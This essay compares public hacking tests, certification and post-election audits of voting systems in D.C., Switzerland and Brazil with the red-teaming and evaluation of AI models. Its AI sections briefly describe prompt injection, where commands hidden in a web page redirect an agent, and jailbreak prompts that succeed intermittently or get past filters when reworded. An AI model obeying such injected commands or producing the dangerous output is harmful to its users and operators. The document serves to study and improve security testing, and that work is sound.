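# What AI evaluation can learn from public hacking tests and statistical audits of voting systems

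## What are public hacking tests and election audits meant to show?

In a public hacking test, or public intrusion test, an election authority or its supplier lets outsiders attack a copy of its voting system for a limited period under published rules. In an election audit, officials check the result after the vote, often by comparing a sample of paper ballots with what the computers reported. Most American voting systems use computers to mark votes, count them or both, and the Congressional Research Service's *Election Systems* (2024) explains that it is hard to tell whether something is wrong with software by looking at it. Both practices respond to this difficulty, and people who test AI models from outside the companies that build them face much the same one.

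### The path of a vote

Election staff first enter the contests and candidates into software that produces an election definition, the file each machine uses to display or read ballots. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting systems, describes a typical arrangement in its *Certificate of Conformance Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026): one program holds the contests, a second lays out the ballots and writes the definition to portable drives, and staff carry the drives to the voting devices. A mistake or sabotage at this stage reaches every machine that loads the file. Most voting devices have no network connection, and the Center for Internet Security's *Vote Capture* concludes that changing a large number of votes therefore usually requires access to the machines or to the devices that program them. An insider may already have that access, but an outside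 attacker has to get malicious code onto a drive or the computer that writes it.

Officials in every state test their equipment before each election, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026). They typically feed in pre-marked ballots and check the machine's count against the known totals. Problems can still get past these tests. CBS News reported in *Ballots in Westchester County being counted after scanner issue on Election Day* (2026) that scanners across Westchester County, New York, could not accept ballots on election day in November 2026, and that officials were still counting the next day. A problem with the barcode on the paper ballots caused the failure, according to O'Bier's *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County* (2026).

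The voter then makes a choice, either on paper or on a machine. The Bipartisan Policy Center puts hand-marked paper at 69% and ballot-marking devices at 27% for 2026. A ballot-marking device is a computer that records the voter's choices and prints them on a paper ballot. The remaining 4% is paperless equipment that stores votes only in computer memory, so there is no independent record to check afterwards.

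When voters mark ballots with a pen, the likely failures are human ones, such as a stray mark or a misread layout. A touchscreen adds others. In October 2026 Stella Parton, Dolly Parton's sister, said that a machine in Nashville had recorded her choice wrongly three times. Tennessee officials decided that she had most likely kept touching the wrong part of the screen, and they found no evidence of deliberate vote switching, Nissenbaum reported in *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (2026). A bug or a malicious program could also make a device print something other than what the voter touched. Only the voter is in a position to notice, which is a weak defense. In a study for the US standards agency NIST, Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues watched 35 people vote both ways and found no strong habit of checking the printed ballot. Some devices also encode the choices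 in a barcode that the scanner reads but the voter cannot, as Verified Voting's *Voting Equipment* describes. The Hart system's polling-place scanner reads the printed text instead. Because a ballot-marking device keeps no other lasting record of the selections, a wrong printout that the voter accepts becomes the official ballot.

A scanner then turns the paper ballots into data. It may save an image of each ballot and a text record of the votes it found there. Many systems collect these records in a single file, often a spreadsheet, called the cast vote record (Votebeat, 2022), though the term can also mean the record of one ballot. A scanner can credit votes to the wrong candidate because it is badly configured or because it has been hacked. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) defines hacking as replacing the legitimate vote-counting software with a program that shifts some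 fraction of the votes to the hacker's candidate. The paper adds that an attacker can do this remotely, even to machines that are supposedly never online, and that it is very difficult to detect. Ballot secrecy makes detection harder still. A bank can ask a customer whether a payment was genuine, but election officials can't ask a voter whether a ballot was recorded correctly, because they have deliberately cut the link between ballots and the people who cast them.

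Finally, software adds up the cast vote records, and officials examine the totals, rule on provisional and absentee ballots and declare the winners. Grotto and Narayan's *Hacking Elections* calls the examination canvassing and the declaration certification. People also speak of certifying a voting machine, but that is a separate act by a different body.

Lucas County, Ohio, made an error at this last stage in the 2026 midterms. A "ballot configuration" problem forced staff to rebuild the election database during early voting. They saved the results from the first two days to external storage but never imported them into the rebuilt system, according to ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026). The county certified totals that omitted 2,567 ballots and showed the Republican Edward Schimmel winning a state House seat by 40 votes. About a week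 later, election workers noticed that their absentee figures did not add up, and the corrected count put the Democrat David Fournier ahead by 312, as Evans reported in *Lucas County missed more than 2,500 ballots* (2026). A recount confirmed Fournier's win. Fournier's wife says she had spotted a mismatch between state and county figures and told the board, Mock reported in *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat* (2026).

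### Three questions and their instruments

For about a week, the official winner in Lucas County was the wrong person. This happened without any attack, and while the paper ballots sat safely in storage. The case helps separate three questions that public arguments about voting machines tend to confuse: whether someone can break the system, whether the system meets a standard, and whether a particular outcome was right.

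Hacking tests check whether someone can break the system. The Election Assistance Commission's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026) describes penetration testing, the professional version, as experts trying to "break into" a voting system under controlled conditions before anyone votes on it. In the federal program, manufacturers and accredited laboratories manage these tests privately. A public intrusion test is carried out by outsiders who accept the published rules. Grotto and Narayan would call these outsiders white-hat hackers, people who stay within legal and ethical norms and look for vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them. A hacking test produces a list of flaws, which may be empty.

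Certification is meant to show whether a voting system meets a standard. A laboratory checks the equipment against written requirements, which in the United States are the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, and the Commission confirms that the evidence supports the laboratory's conclusions. The Commission's document on the Hart system states that certification is not a warranty, a substitute for state or local testing, or a finding that the system is ready for use in an election. A certificate covers only one version in one configuration, so Hart's version 1.1 needed its own, even though it made only limited changes to version 1.0, which had passed in July 2025.

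In the United States these two instruments now overlap. The Commission has required a penetration test of every system submitted for certification since late 2022, and Congress wrote that requirement into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Vendors must attest that they have dealt with any critical vulnerabilities the testers found, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the two instruments still test different things, because a system can satisfy every written requirement and still contain a flaw that nobody thought to write a requirement about. The statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner made a related complaint. According to a summary by the Election Academy (2012), they partly blamed the field's troubles on its reliance on screening equipment before use, while voting software grew more complex and standards were slow to change.

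Audits provide the evidence about results that Stark and Wagner wanted. An audit checks whether a particular outcome was right, and auditors don't need to understand the software to do this because they go back to the paper. Forty-nine states hold some kind of post-election audit, by the Bipartisan Policy Center's count, though the methods differ considerably. The most demanding kind, the risk-limiting audit, has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported winner. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, say that this guarantee holds only if the paper is a trustworthy record of the valid votes. If ballot-marking devices misprinted votes and voters did not check the printouts, the audit will treat the misprinted votes as correct.

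It is unclear whether an audit would have caught the Lucas County error. Evans wrote that the county's audit had apparently missed it, but according to the Associated Press story published by ABC News, the audit took place on December 2, a day after the county announced the discrepancy. The Associated Press account is more convincing because it gives dates. Whether a sample of paper ballots would have exposed the gap also depends on where the auditors drew it from. The two days of ballots that the system had lost track of could turn up in a sample from the whole storeroom, but not in one drawn only from the batches the system had on file.

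Any combination of the three answers is possible. A certified machine may be easy to hack, and a machine that can be hacked may still have counted every vote correctly. Scientists quoted in CTVotersCount's *Elections Should be Grounded in Evidence, Not Blind Trust* insist that the existence of vulnerabilities is not evidence that any particular outcome in 2020 was wrong. A county with sound machines can also certify the wrong winner because someone forgot to import a file.

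### The same questions about AI

AI testing has its own terms, which people use more loosely. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with the consent of its owner or a regulator, to find out how it fails. A red team might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. If an AI agent reads web pages and acts on them, the team might hide commands in a page and see whether the agent follows them. Like a public hacking test, red-teaming checks whether someone can break the system.

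Third-party evaluation is testing by people who do not work for the model's developer, whatever they are testing for. They may attack the model, or they may give it a fixed set of problems and compare its score with a threshold, which is much closer to certification. *AI Red Teaming*, which Spring and Bawa wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines AI red-teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation. Treating the two terms as equivalent loses a distinction, because a developer's own staff can red-team a model, and outsiders can evaluate one without attacking it.

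Assurance is evidence, strong enough for others to rely on, that a stated claim about a system is true. The kind of evidence needed depends on the claim. Showing that a model meets the requirements in a document calls for something like certification, while showing that it gave acceptable answers to a hospital's patients last month calls for something like an audit, because that claim is about outcomes. A red team's findings can contribute to either, but they cannot establish a reassuring claim on their own.

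### Finding a flaw and excluding one

One successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, even if a hundred other teams have tried and given up. Failed attacks can't prove that a system has no flaws, because no list of them covers every possible attack. Even if every team fails, someone with more time, better access or a different idea might still find a flaw.

Testers also cannot assume that an input close to a harmless one is harmless. Spring and Bawa cite a 2021 vulnerability in NGINX, a popular web server, in which changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine. They also cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Engineers can still prove specific properties of specific programs. AI models complicate testing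 further because developers commonly build in some random variation, so an attack prompt that fails once can succeed on the next try.

An audit avoids the asymmetry because it tests a claim about a finite set of paper ballots, such as "Alice received more votes than Bob", rather than the claim that the voting system has no flaws. If the sample leaves doubt, the auditors can keep drawing ballots until they have examined every one. They then know the answer, regardless of any flaws in the software.

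### Where the two fields differ most

Spring and Bawa argue that none of this makes AI special. They say ordinary software has long had safety risks and can also behave unpredictably, so AI testing needs some adaptation but not a drastically different approach. Their argument is persuasive for borrowing hacking tests and conformance tests. It is less persuasive for borrowing the audit, which relies on something that most software, including AI, doesn't have.

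An election produces one countable outcome on a known date. The number of votes is finite (the Hart system's certified limit is 1,750,000 ballots per election), the law defines a valid vote, and no more can be cast once the polls close. A deployed model answers an open-ended stream of inputs. A message of just 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, can take 10<sup>400</sup> forms. Most are gibberish, but the number that make sense is still enormous. Each answer is a separate outcome, often with no agreed rule for whether it was right, and there is no fixed end after which someone could collect and count the answers.

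The other difference is how easily the system can change after testing. Every election brings a new definition file, which is one reason officials test voting systems again each time, but the equipment itself changes slowly. Almost a year separated the certificates for Hart's two versions, and a certificate doesn't cover any alteration to the certified configuration. An AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters at any time, without users seeing any difference on the screen. Evidence about the tested model then applies to the current one only to the extent that somebody can show the changes didn't matter.

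## How do election authorities run public hacking tests, and what do hackers find?

A hacking test provides evidence only about the version tested, so an election authority has to give hackers a faithful copy of its system, and do so early enough that it can fix what they find. It also has to decide who may enter, who judges the reports and whether to pay for them. Switzerland, Brazil and Washington, D.C. made very different choices.

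### Washington, D.C.: an open invitation

In 2010 the District of Columbia planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website in the November general election. Its election board first held a mock election on the site and invited anyone to try to break in. The board had developed the system as an open source project, so attackers could read the source code, and the board also published a network diagram. But the board announced the final start date only three days ahead, and it planned to end the test three days before real voters would start using the site.

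J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, writes in CITP's *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot* that he had long encouraged officials to hold open tests like this one. He quickly put together a small team. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes what the team did.

A voter using the site downloaded a ballot as a PDF, filled it in and uploaded it. The server then encrypted the file by running a separate program, which it started with a text command that included the uploaded file's name. The developers had put the name in double quotation marks, but the server's command interpreter still carries out instructions inside them. So the team uploaded "ballots" with instructions in their file names, and the server carried out those instructions. Using single quotation marks instead would have prevented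 the attack.

The team found this mistake after a few hours of reading the code. Within 48 hours of the site going live, it had almost complete control of the server. It replaced all the ballots already cast with forged ones and changed the software to do the same to later ballots. The team also worked out how nearly every mock voter had voted. The server encrypted ballots before storing them but left the original files in a temporary folder, and the team used the login records to match them to voters. The same folder contained a 937-page file with the ID numbers and PINs that voters were about to use in the real election. Someone had apparently uploaded it to test how the site handled files that were not ballots. The board had to deliver these credentials by post, so it could not have replaced them in time.

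Besides breaking into the voting software, the team got into a network device that still had its factory password, which was listed in an online copy of the manual. From there the team recorded other passwords as administrators typed them, and gained control of routers and switches that the city was about to install in its main network. Two webcams in the server room needed no password, so the team could watch the staff for signs that they had noticed the intrusion. The team also saw attempts to guess the device's passwords from addresses in Iran, China, India and New Jersey, and blocked them. Wolchok and colleagues think these were routine attacks that any machine on the internet attracts, and were not aimed at the election.

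The team erased its traces from the logs but deliberately left one clue by playing the University of Michigan fight song to voters who had finished voting. Officials still took about 36 hours to respond. Their intrusion detection device missed the attack because it could not read the encrypted web traffic that carried it. They found out when somebody on a mailing list asked, "does anyone know what tune they play for successful voters?" The board halted the test five days early, citing "usability issues", and then dropped its plan to accept ballots electronically in November. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot, but they had to print it and post it back.

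The test narrowly saved the city from a serious mistake. The server's logs recorded a handful of attempts by other testers, all simple and unsuccessful. Wolchok and colleagues suggest that the short notice and unclear legal protection kept people away. If the Michigan team had been busy that week, the board would have seen only a few failed attacks, and the website would have seemed ready for use. In *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, Schneier's main worry about such contests is that when a system passes, people will think the result means something.

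### Switzerland: a yearly test and a standing reward

Switzerland requires a public intrusion test for internet voting under Article 10 of the Federal Chancellery's 2022 ordinance on electronic voting, according to Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024). Swiss Post, the national postal company, develops the voting system and has held a test every summer since 2022, each lasting two and a half to four weeks. Anyone in the world can take part. Hackers attack a copy of the live system, and for the 2022 test Swiss Post gave them sample voting cards so that they could go through the whole process of casting a vote (Swiss Post, 2022).

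Hackers send their reports through YesWeHack, a company that runs bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Swiss Post and YesWeHack decide together whether a report describes a real flaw. Swiss Post then rates each confirmed flaw as low, medium, high or critical, and the reward depends on the rating. In an earlier test in 2019, whether a hacker got paid did not depend on how serious the flaw was, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*.

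| Year | Dates | IP addresses | Reports | Confirmed findings | Rewards (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | August 8 – September 2 | – | 2 | 1 low | 500 |
| 2023 | July 8 – 31 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | June 17 – July 3 | 6,923 | 4 | 1 low | 4,500 |
| 2025 | July 28 – August 24 | 2,600 | – | 1 low | – |
| 2026 | July 6 – 24 | 5,479 | 85 | 1 high, 1 medium, 4 low | about 38,000 |

For 2023, the nearest figure covers the whole bounty program, not just the test. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 22 September 2023* (2023) lists 19 reports since the end of June, eight of which concerned the cryptography or the source code.

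The 2026 test produced six findings, far more than the others. Dauner (2026), a Swiss Post spokesman, reported in *Hacker test passed* that the flaw rated high might have let an attacker disrupt the voting server but did not put the votes at risk. Swiss Post also changed the test that year, giving 20 selected testers extra ways to examine the system in detail. Dauner does not say how many of the findings came from them. If most did, Swiss Post would learn more by giving a few good testers deeper access than by attracting a bigger crowd.

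Dauner puts more weight on the number of participants, and points out that the electronic ballot box withstood the attacks despite much higher participation than in 2025. The evidence for higher participation is the rise from 2,600 IP addresses to 5,479, and a total of more than 403,000 accesses. But an IP address identifies an internet connection, not a person. One hacker can use dozens of addresses, and a whole university department can share one. Automated scanners that probe any website they find also add addresses to the count.

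A count of addresses can be a poor measure of how many people seriously tested the system. Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024) reports that only 146 of the 6,923 addresses, about 2%, launched more than 50 attacks over the whole test. Even 50 is few, since an automated tool can make that many attempts in seconds. Yet Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post’s e-voting system* described the participants as 7,000 ethical hackers. Attack counts are just as unreliable. For 2022, Swiss Post reported 60,000 attacks in a press release and almost 70,000 in its annual report.

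More addresses did not mean more findings. The 2024 test had more addresses than the 2026 test but produced only four reports, compared with 85 in 2026. In Washington, one small team caused all the damage. The number of hours skilled people spent on each part of the system would be a more useful figure.

Between tests, hackers can look for flaws in the published source code and documentation and run the whole voting system on their own computers. Swiss Post offers €1,500 to €50,000 for an ordinary flaw in the code, depending on its severity, and up to €230,000 for a way to manipulate votes without the voter or the system detecting it. In March 2026 the program's page listed 396 reports, with an average reward of about €2,087 and a maximum of €40,000, so the biggest prizes have apparently gone unclaimed.

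Most reports earn no reward. Hackers submitted 103 reports in the third quarter of 2025, which included that year's intrusion test, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). Swiss Post and YesWeHack rejected 84 because they could not reproduce the problem or it was not a vulnerability, and 14 were still under review. The remaining five were all low severity, and Swiss Post paid out €4,500 in total. A drawback of inviting everyone is that someone has to read all of these reports.

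One of the five was a ZipSlip flaw. A ZIP archive stores a name and a location for every file inside it. If a program unpacks the files without checking those locations, a malicious archive can place files outside the intended folder, perhaps overwriting a program that the computer will later run. A hacker found that this might be possible in a Swiss Post tool for checking PDF files. Swiss Post replied that the tool runs on a secured computer with no network connection and that using it requires two people. It rated the flaw as low severity but still fixed it. The argument is reasonable, but Swiss Post was rating its own flaw, and it also pays the rewards that depend on the rating.

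Repairs get a more independent check where the federal government is involved, because the Federal Chancellery commissions outside experts to examine the system. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2023) reports that one of these experts, the security company SCRT, found 24 failures to comply with the rules on infrastructure and operation, and later followed them up. SCRT updated its conclusions in November 2023, after a remaining problem was repaired. The bounty's rules give hackers no role in checking repairs, although they can read the corrected code once Swiss Post publishes it.

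### Brazil: approved attacks only

Brazil has about 607,000 electronic voting machines. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) holds a public test of them before each regular election, usually in the second half of the previous year. The test in December 2025 was the eighth since 2009.

Brazil's 2025 public security test began with registration in June and July. TSE's *Edital de Chamamento Público Nº 10/2025* (2025) allowed any Brazilian citizen over 18 to apply, alone or in a group of up to three. The court accepted 149 people, a record, according to TSE's *Relatório Parcial do Teste Público de Segurança dos Sistemas Eleitorais 2025* (2025). Around the end of September, officials compiled the software and sealed it with digital signatures, which fixed the version everyone would attack.

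In October the participants could inspect the source code for up to five working days, but only on the court's premises and in the court's own viewing program. They could not copy anything or take their notes away. They then had until October 24 to submit written attack plans, up to five for each individual or group. A regulating committee could refuse a plan if it was unclear, went beyond the permitted targets or might harm people or damage equipment. It received 109 plans and approved 38, from 31 people. One of the 38 plans was refused at first and approved on appeal, according to TSE's *Resultado da análise dos recursos apresentados para os planos de teste* (2025).

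The biggest difference from Washington is that Brazil requires testers to plan ahead. In Washington, the Michigan team followed up whatever it came across, and nobody could have put the default password or the webcams in a plan five weeks earlier. Brazil's rules allow some flexibility. During the test week, the committee accepted changes to five plans but refused two new plans.

Twenty-six of the 31 people came to the court's headquarters in Brasília for the test, from December 1 to 5. They could not bring phones or other internet-connected devices, but they could look things up on supervised computers. The participants filed 121 requests to bring in equipment, materials or software, and 63 more to have a security measure relaxed. The court gave no prizes. It offered to pay travel and living costs, but participants who took the money and didn't turn up had to repay it.

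An evaluation committee judged the results. Its members included academics, representatives of the federal police, the public prosecutors, the federal audit court, the bar association and the Brazilian Computer Society, and one judge from the electoral court. Most members therefore had no software of their own to defend, unlike Swiss Post's analysts. Participants could not speak publicly about a flaw until the committee's first report came out.

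TSE's *Relatório Parcial da Comissão Avaliadora* (2025) lists three plans that nobody ran, 31 that ended without contributing any improvement and four that contributed one. The regulating committee instead counted 29 plans that participants carried out (ten of them only in part), six that they chose not to carry out and three whose authors did not attend. Its list gives the status of every plan, so it is probably more reliable. If so, six of the 31 attacks counted as unsuccessful never took place, and the correct number is 25. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the failed attacks as evidence of security.

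The four contributions were modest:

- Vitor Guia found that the software for transmitting results, called JE-Connect, used three outdated code libraries with known vulnerabilities. Guia established this from documentation and did not attack anything. The court's technical staff had already found and corrected the problem.
- A group of three, Carlos Alberto da Silva, Ian Zimmermann and Matheus Silveira, discovered that JE-Connect became unusable if someone opened its log window twice and closed it each time with the Escape key. A restart solved the problem. The evaluation committee did not regard it as a security flaw in the usual sense, but noted that it could interrupt the service.
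- The same group found a weakness in the program that prepares data for the voting machines. The program runs with administrator privileges and hides protected folders from ordinary users. By typing a folder's location without the usual backslash, the group could see what was inside. It could not change or run any of the files, but the committee pointed out that a view of the system could help someone prepare a later attack.
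- Lucio Santos de Sá found a ZipSlip flaw, the same type that a hacker had reported to Swiss Post that year. The Brazilian developers had written a defense against it, but the defense only looked for certain patterns, such as two dots in a row, that attackers use to climb out of a folder. An archive that gave a full location, starting from the top of the disk, got past it.

The two committees disagreed about the ZipSlip flaw. The evaluation committee called it a real security flaw but accepted that other defenses had kept de Sá from exploiting it. The regulating committee replied that it was not a real flaw in context, since an attacker would first have to get past the system's authentication, and the system would reject any altered file because its digital signature would no longer match. Swiss Post had defended its own tool similarly. The argument is sound as long as the other defenses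 work, but systems have several layers of defense because any one of them may fail.

The results also come from a limited amount of testing. In the seven earlier rounds, 157 participants carried out 112 plans in 247 hours, according to TSE's *Teste público de segurança dos sistemas eleitorais 2025* (2025). Testing time grew from 32 hours in 2009 to 55 in 2023, but a serious attacker would not have to stop after a week.

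### The finder checks the repair

All three authorities let attackers see the source code, though Brazil restricted how they could use it. Some observers said seeing the code gave the Michigan team an unrealistic advantage. Wolchok and colleagues reply that a determined attacker could get the code anyway, by bribing or threatening a developer or by breaking into a developer's computer. Researchers can't do those things in a test, so giving them the code makes the test more realistic. This is a good argument for sharing the code in any test meant to represent a well-funded attacker.

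Brazil went further than the others in following up on the flaws that hackers found. Its rules require the court to call the finders back to repeat their attacks on the repaired system, in what it calls the confirmation test. Itabira Online reported that federal police officers and researchers from the Federal University of Mato Grosso do Sul returned for this test in May 2024. The question of retesting hardly arose in Washington, because the city abandoned electronic return.

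For the 2025 round, the evaluation committee recommended inviting back the people who found the Escape key bug, the visible folders and the ZipSlip flaw. TSE scheduled their retests for May 13 to 15, 2026. The finders get access to the source code again, and if a repair works, they sign a statement confirming it. If they disagree, they have ten days to submit an objection, and TSE must give a technical reply before it publishes the final reports, scheduled for June 22.

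The rule makes sense because the finder knows how the attack worked and gains nothing by declaring it fixed. A developer who has misunderstood a flaw can write a repair that passes the developer's own tests but leaves the flaw in place. That had arguably happened already with ZipSlip, where the developers knew about the danger but had defended against only part of it.

The procedure has weaknesses, however. If a finder does not come back, the court treats the flaw as fixed, although the finder's absence is not evidence that it is. Finders who do return must repeat their original plan, changing it only where the repairs make that necessary, so they may not be able to try a new way around the repairs.

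For the ZipSlip retest, the evaluation committee wanted the court to make it possible for de Sá to test the fix properly. The regulating committee refused to switch off the other defenses for this, because the software would then behave differently from the real system, and decided that reading the corrected code would be enough. It was right about the difference in behavior, but the original developers had also convinced themselves that their defense worked by reading code. Feeding a malicious archive directly to the unpacking code on a separate computer would have tested the fix without changing the voting system.

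It is not clear how often AI developers invite the person who found a flaw to check the repair. A developer could promise this in the terms of any bug bounty or red-teaming contract, but two parts of the Brazilian procedure would need to change.

Retesting a fix to an AI model may take many attempts. The Escape key bug happened every time, so a single retest could show whether it had gone, but an attack on an AI model may succeed only sometimes. Suppose a prompt gets a model to give dangerous instructions on one try in 20. If the developer changes nothing and the tries are independent, the chance that ten tries in a row will fail is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The finder would need 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

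The other is the rule about sticking to the original plan. A developer can train a model to refuse one prompt, or add a filter that blocks it, but a reworded version may still get through. A finder who is allowed only to repeat the original prompt would then confirm a repair that doesn't work. So whoever finds a flaw in a model needs permission to vary the attack, much as de Sá did to get past a defense that recognized only familiar patterns.

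## What do limits on scope leave untested?

A test's scope is the components, methods, goals and time that its rules allow. A rule that testers may only repeat an approved attack, for example, limits the scope. Every test has such limits, but they are easy to forget when a system passes, because "hackers failed to break in" sounds the same whatever the rules let them try. In 2019 Swiss Post's voting system did well in its public test, yet it contained a flaw that could have let someone forge the evidence of a correct count.

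### Switzerland in 2019

Swiss Post published the system's source code on February 7, 2019, and the four-week intrusion test began on February 25. According to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), about 3,200 people from 137 countries took part and sent in 173 reports. The authorities and Swiss Post confirmed 16, all minor suggestions for improvement. Nobody got into the electronic ballot box, although there was a reward of up to 50,000 francs for a way to manipulate votes without detection (PortSwigger, *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*).

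Meanwhile, other people were reading the source code. Swiss Post counted their 84 reports separately and accepted 28 of them, including three that were critical. It then withdrew the system from the votes planned for May 19.

*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains the critical flaws. They were a small team, new to the code, and inspected only a small fraction of it. Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* reports that the researchers who first published the flaws used a leaked copy of the code because they would not sign the confidentiality agreement.

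### How a forged proof could pass

When a vote arrives over the internet, the system can identify who sent it. Encryption hides the choice, but someone has to decrypt the votes to count them, so the system must first break the link between voters and votes. In the Swiss design, four servers did this in turn. Each one shuffled the list of encrypted votes and re-encrypted every vote, which changed its encrypted form but not the choice inside. Nobody could match the votes by comparing the list going in with the list coming out.

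This protects secrecy, but a dishonest server could replace some votes during the shuffle, and the new list would look just as random as an honest one. Each server therefore had to supply a proof of shuffle, a set of numbers meant to show that the same votes came out as went in, without revealing their order. Auditors put these numbers into fixed equations, and the proof passes if the equations hold.

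The proof works only if the server must commit to some numbers that describe its shuffle before it receives an unpredictable question about them. A server that has swapped votes will then almost certainly fail, because the numbers it committed to will not fit the answer it needs to give. But if it can change the numbers after receiving the question, it can always make them fit.

To commit to a number *a*, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes H<sup>r</sup> × G<sup>a</sup>, which serves as the envelope. H and G are public numbers, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the exponents. To open the envelope, the server reveals *a* and *r*, and anyone can check that they give the published result.

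The server can't change the number it committed to as long as its operator doesn't know how G and H are related. Suppose the operator knows that G = H<sup>5</sup>. To commit to the number 3 with *r* = 10, the server publishes H<sup>10</sup> × G<sup>3</sup>, which is H<sup>25</sup>. The operator can later claim that the number was 1 and *r* was 20, because H<sup>20</sup> × G<sup>1</sup> is also H<sup>25</sup>. Both answers pass the check, so an auditor cannot tell which one the server started with. The same trick applies to the Swiss system, which committed to many numbers at once.

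The Swiss software let each server make its own H and G by choosing a secret exponent for each and raising a common base number to it. The server therefore had information it was not supposed to have about how H and G were related. An honest server would delete the exponents, but no auditor could check that it had. Haines and colleagues published forged proofs that passed verification in the released code. Applying the same equations more strictly would not have helped. The remedy is to generate H and G by a public procedure that prevents anyone from knowing how they are related, and to have auditors check that the server followed it.

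Exploiting the flaw in a real election would have taken more than one dishonest server. In one version of the attack, the server also needed the random numbers that voters' computers had used to encrypt the votes it wanted to replace, which it could have got by infecting those computers. The other version required someone to rig the election's mathematical settings in advance. But the system was supposed to guarantee a correct result as long as one server-side component was honest, and these attacks broke that guarantee.

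The remaining critical flaws came from a different mistake. The software computed the "unpredictable question" from only part of the claim it was meant to test, so a cheat could finish the proof first and then choose a false claim to fit it. Someone who controlled a server could use this to turn selected votes into nonsense. A voter's infected computer could submit a nonsense vote and still show the right confirmation codes. Both attacks would pass the formal checks, though officials would probably notice the invalid votes. One of these errors also affected the older system that four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because the invalid votes would have been noticed at decryption.

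### Why the hackers were unlikely to find it

The shuffle flaw was useful only to someone who already controlled a server or its software. Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* correctly states that the error did not in itself let anyone infiltrate the system. For the same reason, an attack from the internet was unlikely to reveal the flaw. A hacker would first have had to break into one of the shuffling servers, and nobody did.

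The flaw was also invisible from outside. The servers in the test were honest, so they produced honest proofs, which passed, but a forged proof would have passed too. A hacker could have sent the voting website millions of strange inputs without getting a response that hinted at the problem, while a cryptographer could see it in a few lines of code.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery described the test as one security measure among many, so it would be unfair to say that the test failed. The weak point was the Chancellery's justification for the limits. It acknowledged that some of the forbidden attacks involved relevant risks, but said there were more effective ways to control them. It put particular trust in "full verifiability", which was supposed to stop anyone from falsifying votes unnoticed by manipulating a single component. That defense depended on the flawed proofs, so the argument for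 a narrow test relied on something the test did not examine.

Access to the code was not enough either. Haines and colleagues later learned that the software contained unused code for generating the numbers properly. As far as they know, none of the official audits had noticed this. The supplier, Scytl, had also produced a formal proof of the system's security, but it assumed that the shuffle proof was sound.

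### Kinds of limit

The Swiss rules of 2019 barred hackers from attacking the cantons, printing companies and Swiss Post's other services. Voters check their votes against codes on a printed sheet, and the system's designers assumed that the printer was honest. A dishonest printer working with an infected computer could let a voter see the expected codes even though the wrong vote had been cast.

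The organizers restricted methods too. They banned attempts to overload the servers and did not pay for attacks that used fake messages to trick people. Some participants tried to overload the servers anyway, without success. Swiss Post's current bounty program also excludes physical attacks on people, buildings and devices.

A less obvious limit is the attacker's starting position. Under the current Swiss rules, an attack does not qualify if it works only when all four of the system's control components are dishonest. That is reasonable, because every system has to rely on something, but the results then depend on at least one component being honest.

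California took the opposite approach in its 2007 Top-to-Bottom Review. It hired University of California experts to examine voting systems made by Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. The plan called for open-ended research with complete source code, documentation and working machines. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the red teams were to make no assumptions about procedures that might stop an attacker, such as those a county had adopted. The teams showed that all three systems could be compromised under these conditions.

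Some people called this unrealistic. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes a reply from Matt Blaze, who led the team that reviewed Sequoia's source code, saying that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' own security mechanisms did not work properly. His team's 2007 report on the Sequoia system describes significant security weaknesses throughout. The critics still had a point, because the review could not show how likely an attack was in a supervised polling place. It did show that election security depended almost entirely on the supervision, which county officials needed to know.

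Bishop called lack of time the major problem with California's study. The review began on May 31, according to the digital rights group EFF, and the Sequoia code report is dated July 20, about seven weeks later.

The clearest example of a time limit comes from Brazil's 2017 test. Aranha, Barbosa and colleagues took control of a voting machine, as they describe in *Execução de código arbitrário na urna eletrônica brasileira*. The electoral court had removed the cryptographic keys from the code that participants could read, but had overlooked one. That key unlocked the memory cards that install the voting software, each of which can be used on up to 50 machines. The rules limited note-taking, so the team memorized the key one byte at a time to take it to the test bench.

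The team found two software libraries on the unlocked card that lacked the separate digital signatures protecting other files. Because of a mistake in another check, the machine accepted altered versions of these libraries, so the team could add its own code. The team used this code to change the event log, find out how a particular voter had voted and make the screen tell voters to choose candidate 99.

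The team then tried to alter votes after the voter had confirmed them. Every attempt on a real machine took 30 to 40 minutes, because the machine tested itself after each installation. A simple version of the attack stopped the machine from storing votes at all, so the software detected an empty ballot and reported an error. The team had a better version running in simulation but ran out of time to try it on the machine, because officials ended the event at 6 p.m. on the last day. It would probably have worked.

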